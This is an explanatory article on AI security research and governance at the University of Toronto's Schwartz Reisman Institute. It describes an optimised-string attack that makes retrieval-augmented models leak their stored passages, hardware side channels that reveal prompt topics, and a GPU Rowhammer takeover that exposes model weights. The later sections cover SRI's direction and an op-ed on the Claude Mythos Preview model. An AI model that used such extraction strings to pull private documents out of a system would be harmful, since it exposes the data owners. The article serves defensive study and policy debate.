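| Dataset | Contents | Average length in tokens | MARAGE, average (range) | Handwritten command, average |
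|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rag-12000 | Varied web text | 830 | 73% (47–89%) | 21% |
| Rag-minibioasq | Biomedical text | 160 | 78% (57–88%) | 24% |
| Rag-v1 | One to five separate passages | 686 | 92% (76–100%) | 41% |
| Rag-synthetic | Text written by a language model | 297 | 91% (66–100%) | 49% |

Mistral 7B was the model most resistant to the attack on every dataset. The text's predictability mattered more than its length, since the attack worked best on the two datasets whose text was easiest for a model to predict.

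An attacker who does not know which model a service uses can prepare the string on other models. Hu and colleagues tuned strings on three models together and tested them on six more, using the biomedical text. They extracted every passage from Llama 3, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and 62.5% to 68% of passages from Mistral and two versions of Vicuna. Strings tuned on one model extracted 40.5% to 87.5% of passages. Part of the improvement comes from extra attempts, because joint tuning produces a separate string for each model and a passage counted as extracted if any of those strings worked. Llama 3 was an easier test of transfer because one of the three tuning models was a version of Llama 3.

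The researchers simulated the retrieval step by pairing questions with ready-made passages. On the biomedical text, Llama 3 leaked 88.3% of passages when it compared several continuations before choosing one, and 69.3% when it picked words partly at random. The researchers did not test any commercial services, and their largest model had 33 billion parameters, so the results do not show how the leading models of 2026 would respond.

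Telling the model never to repeat its context reduced the handwritten attack to about 1%, but only lowered MARAGE from 79.6% to 78.8%. Telling it to reject jumbled text did no better. Hu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training models to recognise such strings, screening questions for improbable text, and checking answers for passages from the database. Checking answers seems well suited to this attack because the system already holds the documents and can look for exact copies, although an attacker might then try to obtain paraphrases.

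### Patterns in encrypted memory

If the hospital rents its computer from a cloud provider, the provider's hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among customers, could normally read the model and its inputs. Confidential computing aims to prevent this with a trusted execution environment that encrypts a customer's entire virtual machine in memory. In *Relocate-Vote*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2025) assumed that an attacker controls the hypervisor, much as Lie had assumed a hostile operating system when he designed XOM. Lie and Saileshwar led the work, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *University of Toronto team discovers vulnerability at hardware-software boundary in cloud systems*.

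AMD's version, SEV-SNP, encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks. The encrypted output depends on the data and its physical address, so identical blocks look different at different addresses. But the same data at the same address always produces the same output. The hypervisor can also have the hardware move encrypted pages, normally to manage memory efficiently.

A malicious hypervisor can move many pages through one address and see which encrypted value appears there most often. That value usually represents a block of zeros, the most common content of memory. The attacker can then tell which blocks are zero, but still cannot decrypt anything. The attacker also records page faults to find the pages that matter. Lie and colleagues had pointed out the same leak in XOM.

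Yan and colleagues tested three uses of this information on an AMD server processor:

- **Program locations.** Operating systems load code at random addresses to make break-ins harder. For five common server programs, the attack cut about 8.4 million possible locations of a key software library to between 35 and 104 on average. The true location was among them in 49 of 50 runs.
- **Medical images.** The researchers reconstructed the approximate shape of a head from a CT scan while a program was loading or reading it. They had to assemble the final eight pieces by hand.
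- **Language models.** Some models use an operation called ReLU, which turns negative values into zeros and so leaves a pattern that depends on the input. From these patterns, the researchers estimated the latitude and longitude of places named in prompts.

For the language model test, they asked a 13-billion-parameter model for the coordinates of 39,585 places. They trained a simple predictor on 80% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. The predictor explained about 80% of the variation in the coordinates, compared with about 90% in earlier work that had access to a model's full internal values. This was accurate enough to put most places in roughly the right part of the world.

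In this test, however, Yan and colleagues simulated what the attacker would see instead of extracting it from encrypted memory. They also used one fixed question and a version of Llama 2 modified to use ReLU in place of the original's smoother function, which rarely produces exact zeros. The experiment therefore shows that the topic of a prompt can leak from certain models, but not that a hypervisor can read whole prompts.

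The team reported the flaw to AMD in January 2025, and AMD confirmed it and planned a feature update. In its bulletin, *SEV Ciphertext Side Channel Attacks*, AMD credits reports from two research groups. *Heracles* (2025) describes another attack that moves encrypted pages and exploits the repeatable encryption. Disabling page moves is one possible fix, but it would prevent the hypervisor from defragmenting memory or swapping pages to disk.

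AMD's fifth-generation server processors offer another defence, ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted data. It requires suitable memory, and the customer has to request it. When Yan and colleagues checked in 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not offer it. TDX, Intel's equivalent of SEV-SNP, always blocks such reads. AMD also pointed customers to ciphertext hiding in *SNPeek*, its response to a different set of attacks. It considered those attacks outside the threats that SEV-SNP is meant to stop.

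Ciphertext hiding does not protect the wires between the processor and memory, which the attacker in XOM's threat model could tap. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD acknowledged that researchers had compromised encrypted data on these wires, but planned no fix because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Yan and colleagues argue that forcing pages to move could make such attacks more powerful by sending idle data across the wires too, although they did not test this.

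### Flipped bits in graphics memory

Many AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which it has no permission to change. An earlier attack, GPUHammer, used such flips to corrupt data on a GPU. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) extended this to take over the whole computer. Lie and Saileshwar were among the seven authors, and the paper won an award at a leading security conference.

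The attacker only needs permission to run an ordinary program on the GPU. Bit flips corrupt the GPU's page tables, which control the memory each program can use, so the program can read or change anything in the GPU's memory. It then exploits bugs in the NVIDIA driver to gain full control of the host computer, according to a post by Saileshwar quoted in The Hacker News (2026). The attack works even when the computer restricts which parts of main memory the GPU can access. Similar attacks from the same period required that protection to be off, according to a summary in Semiconductor Engineering's *GPU Rowhammer Attacks Beyond Data Corruption* (2026).

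The attacker can also access AI models running on the GPU, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. The hospital would risk tampering as well as leaks, since an attacker who can change the model's parameters can change its predictions.

The team reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025 and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption*. Google paid a bug bounty, and NVIDIA said it might update its existing advice on Rowhammer. The researchers demonstrated the attack on one workstation card, the RTX A6000. Error-correcting memory can repair some flipped bits, but consumer cards without it had no protection against the attack, according to daily.dev's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*.

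## The Schwartz Reisman Institute under Lie, and his case for independent audits

The University of Toronto created the Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) in 2019 with a gift, which Lie put at $100 million, from business leaders Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman. Its first director, Gillian Hadfield, held posts in law and management, and under her the institute concentrated on how to govern AI. When SRI released its plan for 2021 to 2024, she described two aims, building the infrastructure AI needs to achieve its promise and stopping existing laws from needlessly blocking innovation.

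Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had already proposed one way to do this. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), they suggested that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy supervision from a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete for customers. Since companies might choose the most lenient regulator, the government would have to monitor the regulators and withdraw licences from those that failed to achieve the outcomes.

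Hadfield stepped down as director in December 2023. Kelly Lyons, a professor of information and one of the institute's associate directors, ran it for the next six months, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) announced. Lie began a four-year term on 1 July 2024. On the same day, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, two Toronto computer scientists who also worked at Anthropic, took up five-year research chairs at SRI. The university had expanded Hadfield's single chair into two, according to SRI's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI*.

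### The $5.6 million project

Two weeks into Lie's term, the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) and the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) announced $5.6 million over four years for his project "An End-to-End Approach to Safe and Secure AI Systems". NSERC is Canada's main funder of university research in the natural sciences and engineering, and CSE is the country's electronic intelligence agency, which also defends government networks. Lie's group is the first of four research communities that the two federal agencies plan to fund together, according to CSE's *CSE and NSERC to fund research* (2024).

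Lie leads 18 researchers from the University of Toronto, Concordia, Waterloo and York. Five of them have posts at SRI, including Papernot and Sheila McIlraith, an associate director who works on AI alignment. The grant comes to about $74,000 a year for each of the 19 members, enough to fund a student or two but far too little to train a large model. Lie was still struck by its size because CSE "does not provide a lot of funds for academic research", he said in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Director David Lie and collaborators awarded $5.6 million for cutting-edge research*.

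The project follows an AI system from its data to its use:

- **Data.** The researchers want to check that nobody has tampered with data before training, and to clean and manage it. For the hospital, this would mean catching a clinic's false records before the model learns from them.
- **Training.** They are looking for ways to train models when reliable labelled data is scarce, without depending on an outside pretrained model that the owner cannot trust. They also want training to protect privacy.
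- **The trained model.** They aim to make models robust, fair and interpretable, so that people can understand how a model reaches its answers. They also plan to use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property.
- **Compliance and audit.** They intend to write guidelines that help organisations follow regulations and help auditors check them.

The best remedy for SISA's loss of accuracy was to start from a public pretrained model, but this conflicts with the training goal. If an attacker has planted a backdoor in that model, the hospital inherits it.

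SRI bases the project on the idea that safety is "a pipeline problem rather than a model problem". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Research* page, weaknesses in the data carry through to deployment, and no control at a single point will catch them. The poisoning experiments support the claim that weaknesses carry through. The claim about single controls is a little too strong, since retraining without the poisoned records works if someone has identified them all. The published descriptions of the project also leave out the hardware the model runs on, where Lie's group has found some of its most serious attacks.

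The four years are more than half over, and SRI's page on the project lists no papers, tools or guidelines from it. The members have continued to publish on these subjects, but without such a list it is hard to tell what the grant has paid for.

### Advice, plans and people

In March 2025 the federal government appointed Lie and Duvenaud to its new Safe and Secure Artificial Intelligence Advisory Group. The group advises the government and the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute on AI risks and how to reduce them, but cannot make policy. Before Lie took over the Schwartz Reisman Institute, its leader, Hadfield, had served on a separate federal AI council, the institute noted.

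SRI's plan for 2025 to 2028 focuses on safe AI systems, data integrity, and the social impacts of technology. Data integrity is the part closest to Lie's field, since in security it means that nobody has altered data without permission. The plan also calls for interdisciplinary research, influence on policy, and a leading role in AI governance worldwide. To help carry out the plan, the institute appointed a new Advisory Board and its first Scientific Advisory Committee, according to its *What's Happening* page.

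The research leads, professors who set much of the institute's programme, work on a wider range of subjects. Three of the eight for 2025–26 were computer scientists. McIlraith was developing ways for small companies to restrict what their AI agents do, Nisarg Shah was writing software to summarise large sets of public statements fairly, and Ashton Anderson was helping build chatbots meant to encourage patience and generosity. The other five studied trust in AI, artificial companions, creativity, human rights law and the philosophy of technology, according to the institute's *Eight research leads drive SRI’s mission forward with new projects*. None of the eight projects was mainly about defending AI systems against attackers.

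Security gained a stronger presence at SRI when Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security policy, spent the 2025–26 academic year in Toronto. He held fellowships at SRI and at the university's Munk School of Global Affairs & Public Policy. *I'm Spending the Year at the Munk School* (Schneier, 2025) describes his plans for a reading group on AI security and a course on cybersecurity policy. He also joined SRI's working group on trust in AI.

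In an interview for the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI appoints Bruce Schneier as visiting senior policy fellow*, Schneier called companies "basically untrustworthy as a policy partner" because they pursue near-term profit. He wanted universities to build AI models together, outside corporate control, and cited public models from Switzerland and Singapore as examples of what was possible. Six months later, he and Lie made a more moderate case in a newspaper.

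### How far Lie changed the institute

Lie is a security researcher, and when he took over SRI, an institute for AI governance, he wanted to turn it towards safety. He told the University of Toronto that one of his top priorities was to make SRI and the university the main places in Canada, "and perhaps in the world", for research and discussion on AI safety. He announced his new post on his own website under the heading "Advancing AI Safety". The first centre of the 2025 plan is safe AI systems, and his $5.6 million grant is on the same subject.

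However, the grant is weak evidence of a change at SRI and is better understood as funding for a project that Lie brought with him. NSERC and CSE launched the programme in 2023 and announced the award 15 days after Lie became director, so the application must have been submitted before he took over. Thirteen of the 19 researchers on the project do not belong to SRI.

The institute was also moving towards safety before Lie arrived. Its AI safety discussion group has met since 2021, and when SRI announced his appointment, it credited McIlraith with positioning it for a more targeted focus on AI safety. The university chose Grosse and Duvenaud, both safety researchers, when it chose Lie. This suggests that the new direction was as much a reason for Lie's appointment as a result of it. According to SRI, its 2021 plan gave a council of deans the power to approve the institute's strategy and budget.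 Under those rules, a director could not have changed course alone.

The 2021 plan aimed to increase "the range and depth of interdisciplinary research" on AI and society and to foster new fields, and SRI's current research page still states these aims in almost the same words. One of the institute's larger recent projects, on how AI systems might support people's long-term well-being, has US$3.6 million over three years, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing*. That is US$1.2 million a year, slightly more than Lie's security project receives after conversion from Canadian dollars. The institute's first Global Fellow, Kaitlyn Regehr, studies digital culture and will lead a campaign on how AI affects children and young people.

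"AI safety" at SRI also covers more than Lie's specialty. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses "security" only for defence against people who deliberately subvert, manipulate or steal from AI systems. A self-driving car may be safe in ordinary traffic but still open to remote hacking, while a medical system may keep its data secure but still do harm because it is biased. Alignment, the part of safety concerned with whether a model pursues the goals its makers intended, can fail without any attacker. For example, if the hospital's old records show who received intensive care, the model could learn to predict that instead of who needed it.

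Grosse, Duvenaud and McIlraith work on alignment, while Lie's background is in security. When he was appointed, he argued that powerful AI systems may do things nobody anticipated, and that cybersecurity skills and tools would be "absolutely critical" to dealing with this. The argument is most convincing for AI agents that can act on other computers. Engineers can assume that such an agent may be hostile and limit what it can read or change, as XOM did with the operating system. This contains a badly aligned agent but doesn't correct its goals, which is what alignment researchers are trying to do.

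### The op-ed on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so they could repair their software first. It reported that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. Mythos produced 181 working attacks from flaws it found in the Firefox browser, compared with two from Anthropic's previous leading model.

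Lie and Schneier (2026) responded on 14 April with *The Mythos Question*, an article in the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*. They accepted that Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly and that vendors of widely used software should get early access. But they objected that the public had too little information to judge the decision and that one company had made it alone.

Their argument begins with false alarms. Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with Mythos's severity ratings in 89% of the 198 cases they reviewed, but it had not disclosed how often the model flagged safe code. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the full text republished on Schneier's blog, adds that similar models catch nearly every real bug but also report convincing, nonexistent ones in patched code.

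A small calculation shows why the missing figure matters. Suppose the hospital's software has 10,000 functions, of which 20 are vulnerable. If a tool catches 19 of the 20 but also flags 5% of the safe functions, it raises about 499 false alarms, and only one alarm in 27 is real. Contractors could agree with the tool's severity ratings on a selection of real bugs without learning anything about its false alarms.

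This premise was strongest for bugs that a person has to confirm. When a model writes an attack and runs it successfully, as with the 181 Firefox attacks, the attack shows that the flaw is real, and false alarms mostly waste computer time. A reader of Schneier's blog also warned that remarks about false positives might be out of date within a month or two. Even so, Anthropic could have answered the question by publishing one number.

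Lie and Schneier also argued that language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as the Linux kernel and popular browsers. Mythos is probably weaker on the software of medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banks, which is also outside the expertise of most of the 50 chosen organisations. An attacker who knows one of these fields well could make up for the model's weakness there. Lie and Schneier therefore wanted to give access to specialists such as control-systems engineers and medical device security researchers, who could look for the flaws first.

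Lie and Schneier offered no measurements of Mythos on such software, so this part of their case is plausible but untested. Another reader pointed out that industrial and medical software is often so insecure that an attacker hardly needs a model like Mythos. If so, restricting Mythos does little to protect the hospital's infusion pumps, and the hospital needs help whichever model it uses. Lie and Schneier also mention that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller public models. This weakens the case for secrecy, but it also means outside researchers can do some of the work without access to Mythos.

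The last premise concerns who decides which organisations get access. By choosing the 50 organisations, Anthropic also chose which parts of the world's infrastructure would have to wait. It has limited staff and expertise and will miss things, and people who depend on a hospital or power grid will be harmed without having had a say. This objection would hold even if Anthropic had chosen perfectly. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter urging AI labs to give hospitals and infrastructure providers their best models, and governments to help coordinate and fund the defence (The Irish Times, *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing*, 2026). Following that advice would protect more people, but the labs would still decide who got access and when unless governments took a larger part.

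Lie and Schneier made three demands:

1. Internationally coordinated frameworks for independent auditing.
2. Mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures, such as the rate of false alarms.
3. Funded access for researchers from universities and civil society.

They expected regulation eventually, after long consultation. Until then, they wanted companies to share much more information, which they said companies could do without making models like Mythos widely available.

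### Access and the risk of misuse

A third reader of the blog objected that the op-ed never discussed the dangers of the wider access it recommended. If 50 organisations can already leak or misuse a model, he asked, how much worse will it be when professors share it with their graduate students? Attackers can also use a model that finds flaws for defenders, and every new user might be careless, dishonest or hacked.

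The objection applies mainly to the third demand. A company can publish its false-alarm rate without giving anyone access, and auditors can work inside the company under its security rules. Researchers could query a model on the company's computers, with every query recorded, instead of receiving a copy. These precautions make the model harder to steal, but its answers could still help a user carry out an attack.

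Keeping researchers out is also risky, because attackers can use models that nobody controls. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Happening* page, Papernot led research on a new kind of computer worm that hackers could build with free AI models. Pinto (2026) reported in *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* that in September 2026 Papernot proposed that universities act as a "transparency bridge" by testing new models for cybersecurity threats before companies release them. This would give outsiders a chance to influence the decision that Lie and Schneier did not want to leave to one company. But a company could refuse unless a law required it to cooperate. Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets would remove that choice by requiring every company to hire a licensed regulator.
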